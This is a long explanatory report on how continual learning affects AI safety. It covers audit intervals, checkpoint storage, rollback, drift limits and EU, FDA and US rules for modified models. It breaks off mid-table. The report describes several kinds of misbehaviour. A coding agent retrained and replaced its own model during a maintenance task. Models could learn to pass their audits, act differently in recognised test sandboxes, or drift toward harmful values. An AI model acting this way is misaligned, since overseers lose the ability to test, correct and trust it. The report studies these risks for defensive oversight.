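The edit raised accuracy by 1.1 points, using the formula that Chhabra's group used to strengthen refusals, with the sign reversed. If u overlapped with a refusal direction, the edit would also have weakened refusals. The study measured only accuracy and whether answers finished, so its results can't show whether refusals weakened. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), Fan's group wants a person to approve every new version a model makes of itself, after tests of both its safety and its skill. The newspaper had found no independent replication by 26 November.

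A model can also change itself without being asked to. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026) describes a coding agent that retrained and replaced the open model that powered it during a routine maintenance task.

The leading chatbots do not appear to change their weights directly from conversations. Barez wrote in January 2026 that models such as Claude and GPT-4 learn nothing from their users while deployed, and that their apparent memory is stored text. In May Pacchiardi and colleagues still described weight changes after release as a research topic, and in November Fan and colleagues described language models as "trained once, frozen and deployed". Neither later paper examined particular chatbots, so the evidence for late 2026 is indirect. Providers do use feedback from conversations, as OpenAI did with its thumbs-up ratings, but only to train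 a new version that they can test before release.

### When safety training no longer comes last

Developers usually do safety training late and test the finished model, so their fixes last until the next update. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026) calls this a last-mover advantage and argues that continual learning would remove it. *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, the abstract of a 2025 keynote, notes that many alignment techniques assume a single static model.

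Tests before release would be less informative for a model that learns while in use. A developer can run a model through thousands of scenarios but would struggle to imitate months of connected experience, in which one event leads to the next. Some developers filter dangerous knowledge out of a model's initial training data, but a model that learns in use could acquire it later. An attacker could also supply harmful examples one at a time, which are harder to spot than a complete file uploaded for fine-tuning.

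The post also argues that a system's values could shift. A developer can choose training tasks that don't reward bad behaviour, but nobody selects a deployed system's work with alignment in mind. The post compares this to the way jobs can change people. For example, someone who bills by the hour may become less honest about time, and someone who negotiates for a living may become more manipulative.

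It describes two other ways a system's values could change. A system that reflects on conflicting goals might replace them with one simpler principle, as some people move from everyday morality to utilitarianism, and a system that learns in use would keep that principle. Copies that share memories or weight updates could also pass values to one another, and a copy that came to value influence over the future would have a reason to spread that value.

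The evidence for these routes is uneven. The fine-tuning experiments suggest that uncurated work could shift a system's values, although most ordinary work is probably cleaner than the data that caused broad misalignment. The argument about reflection is more speculative, and several researchers disagree with it, according to the post. Spreading between copies would require shared memory or shared weight updates, which developers can choose not to build.

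### Limits, repeated training and notes

According to *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, all these risks are worse if the updates are unbounded and unreadable. Updates are bounded if the system can't drift arbitrarily far from the version the developer tested. Barez similarly suggests re-testing a system whenever it has drifted too far. A tiny change in the weights can make a system comply with a request it used to refuse, so a limit on drift would have to cover behaviour as well as the size of the weight change.

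Barez also hopes to check a model's internal mechanisms after each batch of updates. If 50 features were responsible for refusals, a program could check those 50 and might detect damage before the behaviour changed. The toxic persona feature gave such an early warning. But the best place to look can move, as the best layer for strengthening refusals did in Chhabra's fine-tune, so checking the old place could give misleading results. Barez accepts that the tools for tracking mechanisms as a model learns are not mature.

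Developers could also restore the last-mover advantage by repeating the safety training. The post describes a hypothetical provider that gives a learning model a little character training each day before redeploying it, to reinforce the personality and values the developer wants. A company with a release cycle like Cursor's could add this step. It would probably preserve most refusals, as replaying safety examples did in Alssum's experiments. But it might also hide a problem without fixing it, as some repairs of misaligned models did, and a daily test could then miss the problem. The fast cycle would also let a developer correct a new kind of mistake soon after seeing it, without waiting months for the next release.

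Learning through weight updates may also stay rare because notes are good enough. A system could learn a company's procedures by writing them down, and staff could read the notes, filter them and delete the bad ones. Notes would also give monitors something to check besides the system's answers. According to the post, notes are sufficient for most on-the-job learning, and AI companies are somewhat unlikely to offer the public systems with unbounded, unreadable updates. One risk of notes is that a system whose personality is stored in a few text files is easier to copy than one whose personality is in its weights.

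Byrnes, whom the post quotes, doubts that notes could support the most ambitious kind of learning, such as inventing a new field of science and then building others on it. He thinks that would require changing the weights, and that language models probably can't do it at all. If he is wrong about language models, companies might keep models that learn this way for internal research and release tested snapshots to everyone else. According to the post, though, people would probably release open models with unbounded updates once the methods became common. If those models were much more capable, commercial developers would be under pressure to follow.

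## How often to audit, what to save and how to roll back

A model that learns every day has no natural moment for its next inspection, so its developer has to choose one. Suppose the developer audits the current version every T days, and a fault starts at a random time between two audits. The next audit comes T/2 days later on average. If each audit finds the fault with probability p, there are on average (1 − p)/p misses before a success, and each miss adds another T days. The expected exposure, meaning the time that users spend with the faulty model, is therefore

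T/2 + T(1 − p)/p.

Weekly audits that each have a p = 0.8 chance of catching a problem take an average of 3.5 + 1.75 = 5.25 days to find it. The first term is the average wait for the next audit, and the second is the average delay from audits that miss the problem. Daily audits with p = 0.3 take 0.5 + 2.3 = 2.8 days. The weaker test finds the problem sooner because it runs more often, and it also costs less overall if one run costs less than a seventh of a weekly audit.

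Factory engineers use the same formula to decide how often to sample a production line, according to lecture slides from the University of São Paulo (USP). By the slides' formula for false alarms, a test run every T days, with probability α of a false alarm each time, produces one every T/α days on average. At α = 1%, that is every 100 days for the daily test and every 700 days for the weekly one.

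The value of p depends on the size of the fault and the number of questions. Jerry Kaplan measured this in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, using 30 questions about self-interest, such as whether a model would take resources its task doesn't need, and asking each in six wordings. On a small Qwen model that reasons before it answers, the test could detect a change of about 3 percentage points with p = 0.8. On models whose answers varied more, the smallest change it could detect with the same p was about 6.5 to 11 points, and detecting a 5-point change would have taken 50 to 140 questions. Halving the detectable change takes four times as many questions.

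### Tests that share a blind spot

A test that misses a fault because it doesn't include the right questions will miss it again the next day, but the formula treats each audit as a fresh chance to find the fault. Suppose that the daily test has a 40% chance of finding each fault in three quarters of cases and no chance in the rest, so its average p is still 0.3, and that a thorough audit every 90 days finds every fault.

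| Kind of fault | Share of faults | Daily chance of finding it | Average exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible to the daily test | 75% | 40% | 2 days |
| Invisible to the daily test | 25% | 0% | 45 days |
| All faults | 100% | 30% | 12.75 days |

The formula predicted 2.8 days. A daily test that caught every visible fault would cut the average exposure by only about one day, whereas running the thorough audit monthly instead of quarterly would cut it by 7.5 days.

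Safety engineers know this problem from equipment that gets only partial tests. In an example from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, a full test comes after four years, and by then the untested part accounts for most of the chance of failure. Rausand and Lundteigen write in *Imperfect Proof-Testing* that a fault the test cannot reveal may stay hidden for the equipment's life unless a real emergency exposes it or an overhaul renews the system.

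Kaplan fine-tuned the Qwen model on medical advice, three quarters of it subtly harmful. With reasoning switched on, its answers to the self-interest questions were indistinguishable from those of a model trained only on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, the same weights gave the aligned answer 30 percentage points less often, and the share of harmful answers to new medical questions was 42% instead of 2%. A developer who tested the model daily with reasoning on would have passed it every time. Kaplan recommends testing with reasoning both on and off, since operators often shorten or disable it to save money.

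Repetition can also make a test worse. Barez warns that a model that learns while in use may learn from the audits themselves and get better at passing them. In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Stephanie Chan raises the same concern and says today's safety evaluations take too many resources to repeat continually. She calls for fast evaluations that need few resources and that models do not overfit to. A developer can reduce the problem by switching off learning during tests. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language-model systems, recommends testing each update on both a permanent set of questions, so that versions can be compared, and a fresh set.

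### Choosing when to test

The best interval depends on how fast the model changes. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, derive a simple rule for it. If c is the cost of one audit, q the rate at which uncertainty about the system grows each week, and κ the cost of that uncertainty to the company, the cheapest interval is approximately

h = √(2c / (κq)),

provided that each audit is precise. Suppose an audit costs $5,000, and every week since the last one adds $100 to the weekly cost of relying on old results. The company should then audit every √(2 × 5,000 / 100) = 10 weeks. If the system drifted four times as fast, the answer would be 5 weeks.

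Zhang and Esposito applied part of this to an AI agent that interviews job applicants by voice and video. Between March and August 2026, human reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches, about one every two weeks. The company paid the reviewers about $7,800 a month. Zhang and Esposito did not know what a failed interview cost the company, so they could not calculate the best interval between evaluations. Instead, they estimated that after about five weeks without an evaluation, the company could no longer tell whether a change as large as its biggest update had happened. The uncertainty range is 1 to 21 weeks because 14 batches are too few to measure drift well. The estimate also assumes steady drift, but the scores changed in a few jumps.

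In this study, reviewers typically signed off a score about seven days after the interview, and that delay adds directly to users' exposure. Weekly audits with p = 0.8 would then leave users exposed for about 12 days. The company also received findings every two weeks but changed the production system only three times in five months. An audit reduces exposure only if someone acts on it, so a company with slow repairs may gain more by speeding them up than by testing more often.

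A fixed calendar schedule does not account for how much the model has changed since the last test. The developer could instead schedule audits by the number of updates, which works well when each update is a distinct release. *The Moving Target* (2026) reports benchmark scores for four families of open chat models across eight changes of release. The change in score from one release to the next had a standard deviation of 7.5 percentage points for safety and 12.9 for fairness. The study supports testing again at each new release, but it did not test whether a fixed number of months suits every model. Counting updates becomes impractical when they are very frequent. *Sona Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that trains on its users' actions and puts new weights into service every 10 minutes.

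The number of updates is also a poor guide to their effect, since one update can do more damage than a hundred others. Barez suggested a third option, which is to audit the model when its distance from the inspected version passes a limit. *RADE* suggests a simple measure of distance, the share of test requests on which two versions choose different outcomes, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. *RADE* compares consecutive versions, but comparing each version with the inspected one would also catch slow drift.

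A low average can hide a serious change. If 10 of 10,000 test requests concern nerve agents and an update makes the model comply with all ten, the measure would be only 0.1%, while a harmless update that makes the model ask for clarification more often might score 5%. The developer therefore needs a separate limit for each group of dangerous requests. The measure also misses changes in the content of an answer, so a model that starts giving bad medical advice instead of good would score zero.

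The developer or a customer can also wait for a sign of change before auditing again. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) advises organisations that use a provider's model to treat a retirement notice, a redirect to another model or a changed fingerprint as a reason for a new audit. Retirement notices and redirects are good triggers, but fingerprints are less useful because OpenAI's change so often.

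Alarms cover only the changes that somebody records or a monitor detects. In the interviewing agent, the largest shift in the main score came in late May, seven weeks after the previous production update, and the company's log of production changes did not explain it. An unlogged change, an update by the model's supplier or a different mix of applicants could have caused it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) similarly criticizes one developer's policy for tying some re-evaluations to noticeable gains in capability, because a jump may be too large for the existing safeguards by the time anyone notices it. A sensible design therefore schedules audits by calendar and uses alarms and distance limits to bring them forward.

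### Which copies to keep

An audit that finds a fault is much more useful if the developer still has the earlier versions, but saving every version in full takes a lot of storage. A model with 7 billion weights takes 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so saving a new version every five hours would take about 25 terabytes a year. If each update were a rank-8 adapter with 0.4% as many numbers as the full model, as in the earlier example, it would take about 55 megabytes, and a year of updates would fit in 100 gigabytes.

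Full fine-tuning changes every weight, so the difference between two versions can take as much space as the model itself. If each version is saved only as its difference from the one before, losing one file makes every later version unrecoverable. The developer can limit that loss by saving a full copy after, say, every 50 updates.

Keeping separate copies for each user multiplies the storage needed. If ten million users each have a 55-megabyte adapter, one snapshot of every adapter takes 550 terabytes, and keeping daily snapshots for a year would take about 200 petabytes. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* warns that the cost of many snapshots could become prohibitive, especially for systems that also have large memories.

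A developer can also keep the training data and recompute a lost version. To do this, the developer has to apply the updates in their original order, because a different order can produce different weights. For example, suppose a single weight starts at 0 and each update moves it halfway to a target. If the targets are 1 and then 0, the weight ends at 0.25, but if they are 0 and then 1, it ends at 0.5. Even in the original order, small differences in hardware and random choices can make the recomputed weights differ slightly from the originals. The data are still worth keeping because they let the developer see what an update taught the model and retrain without the bad part, but keeping data from users raises the same privacy problem as replay.

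*Look Before You Launch* (2026) describes a working system of this kind for a much simpler model, which predicts how fast computing jobs will run. Every night a program retrains the model and saves an unalterable copy, together with a snapshot of the history that the model uses. The live service finds the current copy through a pointer, so switching versions means changing the pointer. The company deletes copies after a limited time, after which nobody can reproduce results from them.

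The time limit for keeping old copies should be longer than a fault can stay hidden. In the example with quarterly audits, an invisible fault can go unnoticed for 90 days, so a developer that kept copies for only 30 days might find the fault after deleting the last good version. Whatever the limit, the developer should keep the inspected version. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) recommends testing each fully retrained model against a frozen baseline of behaviour and keeping the old checkpoint in case the new one fails.

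The developer also needs to save the test. In the interviewing study, two reviewers who scored the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations. The average score stopped rising when the stricter one joined, although the agent had improved. Replacing the language model that grades a developer's audits can distort scores in the same way. *Auditing a Moving Target* recommends saving the prompts and scoring rules for each audit and a record of which model answered each request.

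### Finding the update that caused a fault

Suppose the inspected version was sound, the developer has saved 64 checkpoints since, and the latest one is faulty. Testing them one by one could take 63 tests. Testing checkpoint 32 first is much faster. If it is faulty, the fault began somewhere in 1 to 32, and otherwise in 33 to 64. Each further test halves the range, so six tests find the checkpoint where the fault first appeared.

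This search works only if the fault persists once it appears. If it appeared at checkpoint 10, disappeared at 20 and returned at 40, checkpoint 32 would look sound and the search would end at 40. The developer would then examine the data behind update 40 and might never look at update 10. Gradual changes cause a similar error. For the copy that a user's weekly objections wore down over 41 weeks, the search would end at week 41, although that week's update was no different from the 40 before it.

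The search also needs a reliable test. If the test misses a faulty checkpoint 20% of the time and never raises false alarms, the chance that all six results are right is about 53%. Testing each checkpoint three times takes 18 runs and raises that chance to about 98%, but only if the misses are independent. They aren't independent if the test consistently misses a certain kind of fault.

### What a rollback restores

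Restoring the inspected checkpoint brings back exactly the same weights, so the inspectors' test results, probes and features apply again, as long as the system prompt and serving software are also the same. Restoring it can also be quick, as it was with GPT-4o.

A rollback does not undo what the faulty version did. An agent may already have sent emails, deleted files or published code. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) examines five software frameworks that save and restore agents in the middle of a task, and finds that the restored state often no longer matches the outside world. For instance, an agent that paid a bill after the checkpoint might pay it again when it resumes. If the faulty version left notes, they can also mislead the restored one unless someone removes them.

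The fault may also have spread to other models, as the goblin habit did to GPT-5.5. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) argues that a rollback has to cover everything that descends from the faulty version, including merged checkpoints, inherited adapters, cached results and other agents that relied on it. A developer that claims to have fixed a fault should say which descendants it repaired and tested, and which it could not reach. The survey also proposes that users and auditors be able to challenge the claim and reopen the case.

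Rollbacks need particular care when a customer has trained an adapter BA on the faulty weights W′, because restoring the old weights W produces W + BA, a combination nobody has tested.

Rolling back also discards whatever the model learned since the checkpoint, including any repairs to its refusals. If the last good version is 45 days old, the developer loses 45 days of useful learning. The developer can repeat the training without the bad data if it kept the data and knows which part was bad. The retrained model is a new version and needs its own inspection.

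### Limits on drift, resets and simulated use

Developers could make faults rarer by limiting how far a model may move from the inspected version. *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026) describes a way to choose fine-tuning data under such a limit. The method compares the outputs of the new and original models on reference data unrelated to the task. It measures drift as the Kullback-Leibler divergence between them, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and looks for the update that helps the task most within a fixed drift limit. *Drift-Constrained Optimization* (2026) also sets the limit before training and treats fine-tuning as a choice of direction within it, which fits the earlier calculation about refusals.

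Both apply the limit to a single fine-tuning job, and giving each update a separate limit would not keep the total drift small. For small updates, this kind of drift grows with the square of the distance moved. Ten updates in the same direction, each with a drift of 0.01 from the previous version, produce a drift of about 10² × 0.01 = 1 from the inspected version, not 0.1. Total drift therefore always has to be measured from the inspected version.

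*Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) gives a mathematical limit for a whole series of training steps. The method removes from each step the part that would directly increase the model's error on safety examples. Some damage remains because the error surface is curved, and after all the steps it is at most

(L/2) × (the sum of the squared step lengths),

where L measures the curvature. If L is 10, a thousand steps of length 0.01 can raise the safety error by at most 0.5, and ten thousand steps of length 0.001 by at most 0.05. The guarantee assumes that the method identifies the harmful part perfectly, and L is hard to know for a large network. It also covers only the kinds of requests in the safety examples.

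A stronger measure is to return to the inspected version at regular intervals, whether or not anyone has found a fault. Like the engineers' overhaul, this removes faults that no test can detect. If the developer resets the model every 30 days, a hidden fault lasts 15 days on average, compared with 45 under the quarterly audits. The model loses up to a month of learning at each reset, and relearning from the same data could bring back the fault. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests the less drastic precaution of withholding each weight update until a monitor has approved the output that the model would learn from. Both this and daily character training remain proposals.

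*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes a trial of simulated use with agents that learn by storing notes on past tasks. The agents worked through harmless household and web tasks, and in the household setting researchers measured every 20 steps how often attacks on the agents succeeded. The attack success rate rose sharply at first and stayed high, and none of the agents returned to its original level of safety. In runs of more than 800 steps, safety declined further. The result may not hold for agents whose weights change. If it does, developers should test most often just after release, and the formula's assumption that faults start at random times would be wrong. Measuring one agent every 20 steps for 800 steps takes 40 evaluations.

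Pacchiardi and colleagues propose simulated histories that would go further, since some systems would choose their own next task. They warn that a system might behave differently in the sandbox if it recognises it. They also suggest that a monitor could automatically roll learning back as well as pause it. These are plans, and the only working forecast they cite predicts how a language model's behaviour will change as information accumulates in its context, while its weights stay fixed.

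## Legal rules on modified models and changes approved in advance

A developer that audits its model every month usually does so by choice and can stop at any time, but the law can require it to check again. Lawmakers then have to decide which changes require a new assessment, and whether the company that built the model or the one that changed it is responsible for the changed version.

The US Food and Drug Administration approves some changes to AI models in medical devices before anyone makes them. It does this to avoid requiring a new assessment after every change, which would leave a company that retrains its model each week with unmanageable paperwork or make it stop improving the model, without letting one approval cover whatever the model later becomes.

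### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices, including software that reads scans. A manufacturer that makes a significant change to an authorised device normally has to apply again. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025) explains that this suits AI badly because the software may need repeated adjustment to work at its best, and each adjustment could require a new application.

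In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA the power to approve a predetermined change control plan, which the manufacturer submits together with the device. The FDA (2024) announced its first final guidance on such plans for AI two years later. The current version, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), asks for three things:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make.
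- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

Suppose a program finds 92% of the fractures in a set of X-rays. Its plan allows retraining on X-rays from new hospitals if each new version finds at least 90% of the fractures in a sealed set of 1,000 cases. A version that finds 91% can go straight to hospitals, but one that finds only 89% cannot. Nor can a version that also looks for tumours, because the plan doesn't mention them. According to Mondaq's *FDA's Final Guidance Provides Practical Approach for AI-Enabled Devices Implementing Post-Market Modifications*, a manufacturer needs no further authorisation for changes that follow the plan, but should document them well.

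An early example is Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff without specialist training take ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020 along with a plan for later changes to the software, almost three years before Congress wrote such plans into law.

If the fracture plan had allowed each version to be one percentage point worse than the one before, ten updates could have taken the program from 92% to 82% without breaking the rule. A fixed floor of 90% prevents this. An impact assessment of all the changes together also prevents it, provided the manufacturer compares the result with the device the FDA authorised.

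One objection to these plans is that the FDA approves the test but does not review each new version before it is used on patients. A retrained version that really finds only 88% of fractures would have about a 3% chance of passing the 90% test by luck. If the manufacturer trains twenty versions of this quality and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 45%. A sound protocol must therefore limit the manufacturer's attempts or require new cases for each one.

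Another objection is that the plan covers only what its writers foresaw. This is a modest problem for a fracture detector, because the device does one thing and its errors can be counted. A general chatbot has no fixed set of tasks, and narrow training can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects (emergent misalignment). A plan for a chatbot would need tests well outside the subject of each update, and nobody could be sure they were broad enough. The device rules are therefore a good template for a bank's customer-service assistant but a poor one for the general model it is built on.

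### Substantial modification in the EU

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems. These include AI used as a safety component in certain products, and AI for listed purposes in eight areas such as recruitment, education and law enforcement. Before selling such a system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy.

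Under Article 3(23), a change made after a system has gone on the market is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment, and if it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment for the modified system.

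Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that keeps learning after release do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance, at the initial assessment, and described them in the technical documentation. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, Schnurr (2026) adds that learning has to stay within the limits set in the risk assessment. For example, a provider of software that ranks job applicants might document that it will retrain every month on new applications and keep the shortlisting rates of men and women within three percentage points of each other. If the gap grew to five points, the change would fall outside what the provider had planned.

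This resembles the FDA's plan, which the FDA reviews before the device goes on sale. But among the purposes on the AI Act's list, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessors, so the provider of the hiring software assesses itself and sets its own limits. Schnurr points out that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the initial assessment. A provider that documents a wide range of future changes will rarely need a new assessment. The Act would protect people better if regulators insisted on measurable limits.

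Schnurr cites the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules, under which manufacturers reassessing a modified product need not repeat tests on aspects that the modification does not affect. This works well for a machine with a new motor, because an engineer can tell which parts the motor affects. It is harder to apply to a fine-tuned language model, because ordinary instruction data can weaken refusals. The provider would need to rerun some of the old tests to find out which aspects the update had not affected.

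### Hard cases

Schnurr works through the example of a retailer that buys high-risk software to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The paper belongs to a series that Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported, among others, and it puts some weight on sparing companies unnecessary assessments. But the cases it describes are difficult on any view:

| What happens | Do the weights change? | Is it a substantial modification? |
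|---|---|---|
| The retailer also uses the tool for promotions, with staff records and video analysis | Possibly | Probably, unless the initial assessment covered it |
| The retailer uses the tool for all its job openings | No | Unclear: the purpose is similar but more people are affected |
| The retailer retrains the tool on the past year's applications | Yes | Unclear: results may shift between demographic groups |
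| The retailer changes the ranking criteria and lowers the cut-off in the vendor's settings menu | No | Unclear: the risk may change although the model does not |
| The vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the tool with a newer one | Yes, all of them | Depends on whether the initial assessment allowed for it |

A change of settings can therefore matter legally even when the weights stay the same, and a complete replacement of the model might not matter if the provider planned for it. So a company cannot answer the legal question by comparing two checkpoints. The rule is sensible, since an applicant who loses a job to a lower cut-off is harmed whether or not anyone retrained the model.

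Changing one system can also affect another that relies on its output. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one system to estimate the risk of surgery and another to warn nurses when a patient's condition worsens. The warning system sets its alarms according to the risk estimate. Suppose patients above 10% risk get sensitive alarms. The vendor of the risk system then retrains it on more recent patients, and an elderly patient's estimate falls from 12% to 9%. The new estimate may be more accurate, but the patient now gets a less sensitive alarm from a warning system that its vendor tested with the old estimates. The update may count as a planned change to the risk system, and the warning system itself has not changed, so the rules might not require either vendor to do a new assessment.

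Schnurr recommends that regulators publish criteria, a list of typical changes at each layer (the model, the surrounding software, the safeguards and human oversight), and examples of changes that do and do not count as substantial modifications. EU guidance on medical devices already includes such examples and a flowchart. Under draft guidance on the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, the question for a software update is whether it opens new routes of attack or makes a known risk more likely. As of June 2026, the Commission's AI Office was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification.

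### Who answers for the modified system

Under Article 25 of the AI Act, anyone other than the original provider who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and must assess it. In Schnurr's example, the retailer that adapts the hiring tool for promotions could unintentionally become responsible for the system it bought.

The same happens to a company that gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. If a firm builds a tool that sends CVs to a general-purpose chatbot and returns a ranked shortlist, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even though it hasn't changed any weights. Schnurr notes that it is much less clear whether a firm becomes a provider if it gives all its staff a general assistant and some of them use it to summarise or compare applicants. A strict reading would turn a great many employers into providers. The rule fits even less well when an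 agent starts ranking candidates on its own, because no person decided to change its purpose.

Article 25(2) requires the original provider to give the new provider the information and technical access needed to comply, unless the original provider had clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. Article 25(4) requires written agreements with suppliers of components. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, made breaches of both duties subject to fines. The threat of fines should help a company find out how its supplier tested a model, since a new provider without the old test results has no baseline for measuring a change.

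### The dates after the 2026 Omnibus

Companies do not yet have to follow the high-risk rules. The Omnibus delayed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems used for a listed high-risk purpose, and set a start date of 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time.

It also clarified what happens to systems already on sale. The rules will apply to a system that went on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. More units of the same type and model can also be sold without new obligations as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

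For most older systems, then, the high-risk rules apply only if the system is updated. Suppose two vendors start selling similar hiring tools in November 2027. One leaves its tool unchanged and can sell it for years without a conformity assessment. The other redesigns its tool in 2028 to reduce bias and must then meet every requirement. The exemption spares companies from reworking products they built before the rules applied, which is a fair aim, but it rewards the vendor that makes no improvements. The Omnibus does not specify whether retraining alone can count as a significant change of design.

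### One third of the original compute

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models that companies build products on. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk" and requires its provider to assess and reduce that risk.

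If the original provider changes its own model, the guidelines count the result as the same model. This covers further training, distillation, quantisation and merging, before or after release. The provider of a model with systemic risk must therefore keep assessing that risk for as long as the model exists, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions. Because this duty is continuous, an approval does not expire under these rules.

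The guidelines set a different rule for changes by other companies. A modifier becomes the provider of a new model only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original. A modifier that does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it uses a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ for any other.

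Consider an adapter for a model with 14 billion weights, the size of model that Turner and Soligo's group made broadly misaligned with adapters. A customer trains it on 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each, or 3 million tokens in all. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so the job uses about

6 × 14 billion × 3 million ≈ 2.5 × 10¹⁷ operations.

If the original model trained on 15 trillion tokens, its training took five million times as much compute as the customer's job, and the customer would have to train on 5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. The fallback figure for a model without systemic risk, about 3.3 × 10²², is still about 130,000 times the compute used in the job.

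A lower threshold would not solve this. According to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*, an earlier draft set the threshold for modifiers at around 3 × 10²¹, which is still more than 10,000 times too high to cover the adapter. Quantisation and merging need no training compute, so no threshold above zero would cover them. If four companies in a row each added training worth 30% of the original compute, none would exceed the threshold, although together they would have used more compute than the original developer.

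The guidelines are not binding, their compute test is only indicative, and the Commission says each case needs its own assessment. A small modification that greatly increased systemic risk might therefore trigger the duties under the general wording, though a company that wanted to avoid them would naturally cite the compute threshold.

One argument for the threshold is that a company can work out its compute before it starts training, without running evaluations or interpreting their results. A Commission spokesperson made this point about the 10²³ test and called it fairly straightforward, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. A relative threshold also treats large and small models alike, because the compute needed to train on a given amount of text grows with the number of weights. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that most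 fine-tuning will not trigger a provider's duties, and presents this as support for innovation. Around 200 new Qwen derivatives appear every day, and a rule that covered them all would produce more paperwork than the AI Office could review.

Even if the threshold covered the adapter, the resulting duties would be limited. A modifier that becomes the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model has to document its modification, summarise its new training data and have a copyright policy, but it does not have to test whether the model has started to give harmful advice. Only a modifier of a model with systemic risk has to evaluate the result. The duties fit the threshold reasonably well, since both concern who has built something like a new model, but neither was designed to find small changes with large effects.

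For models that customers fine-tune on a provider's service, a footnote in the guidelines may matter more than the threshold. According to the footnote, control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding who has modified a model. The provider keeps the weights when customers fine-tune through an interface, so regulators could treat the fine-tuned version as the provider's own continuing model, whose risks the provider must assess. If a customer instead downloads the weights and trains the same adapter itself, the modification falls below the threshold and nobody has to assess the result.

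### New reports on frontier models

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers models with systemic risk and requires each signatory to give the AI Office a report explaining why it considers its model's risks acceptable. The company must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this explanation, such as further training that changes the model's capabilities, access to new tools or a serious incident. If the cause is a deliberate change, the company must finish the update before releasing the change. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, for instance if the model has not changed.

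This comes close to an inspector's question of whether the earlier argument for safety still holds. But the company judges this for itself, and a company that has not tested for a fault may have no reasonable grounds to suspect one. The six-month limit helps only if the new tests cover something the last ones missed.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a transparency report before or when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law does not define substantial modification, but developers with annual revenue above $500 million must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial enough to need a report. Outsiders can therefore read the criterion and complain if a developer ignores it, but a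 developer can choose a lenient one.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments in 2026 brought it close to the California law, and it similarly requires reports for new and substantially modified models. Neither law puts these duties on a company that only fine-tunes another company's frontier model with a small amount of compute.

The developers' own policies have used several triggers for reassessment. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 called for a full assessment when a model had four times the "effective compute" (compute adjusted for better training methods) of the last one assessed, or when six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. The February 2026 rewrite relies more on a regular schedule, with risk reports every three to six months.

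OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covered new frontier models, smaller updates that brought an unexpectedly large gain in capability, and existing models when the company changed the conditions of use enough to make an earlier report inapplicable, for example by letting customers fine-tune the model. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 called for a further assessment of later versions that had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better, until the company retired the model or released a more capable one.

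An update can make a model more dangerous without making it more capable, though it makes sense to watch for gains in capability if the main worry is that a model might help someone make a weapon. Fine-tuning that weakens refusals teaches the model no new chemistry, but makes it more likely to reveal what it already learned. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 also showed no alarming jump in ability. Wording like Google DeepMind's could leave such an update without a new assessment, whereas OpenAI's rule on changed conditions of use would at least have applied on the day it opened a model to fine-tuning. Developers may still run shorter tests on every release, but a commitment to do so matters most when a company is in a hurry.

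### What each trigger misses

The rules use four main kinds of trigger: compute, intended purpose, measured behaviour and date. The table applies each trigger separately to five updates and assumes that someone has a duty to act on it.

| Update | One third of the compute | New purpose | Change in measured behaviour | Fixed date |
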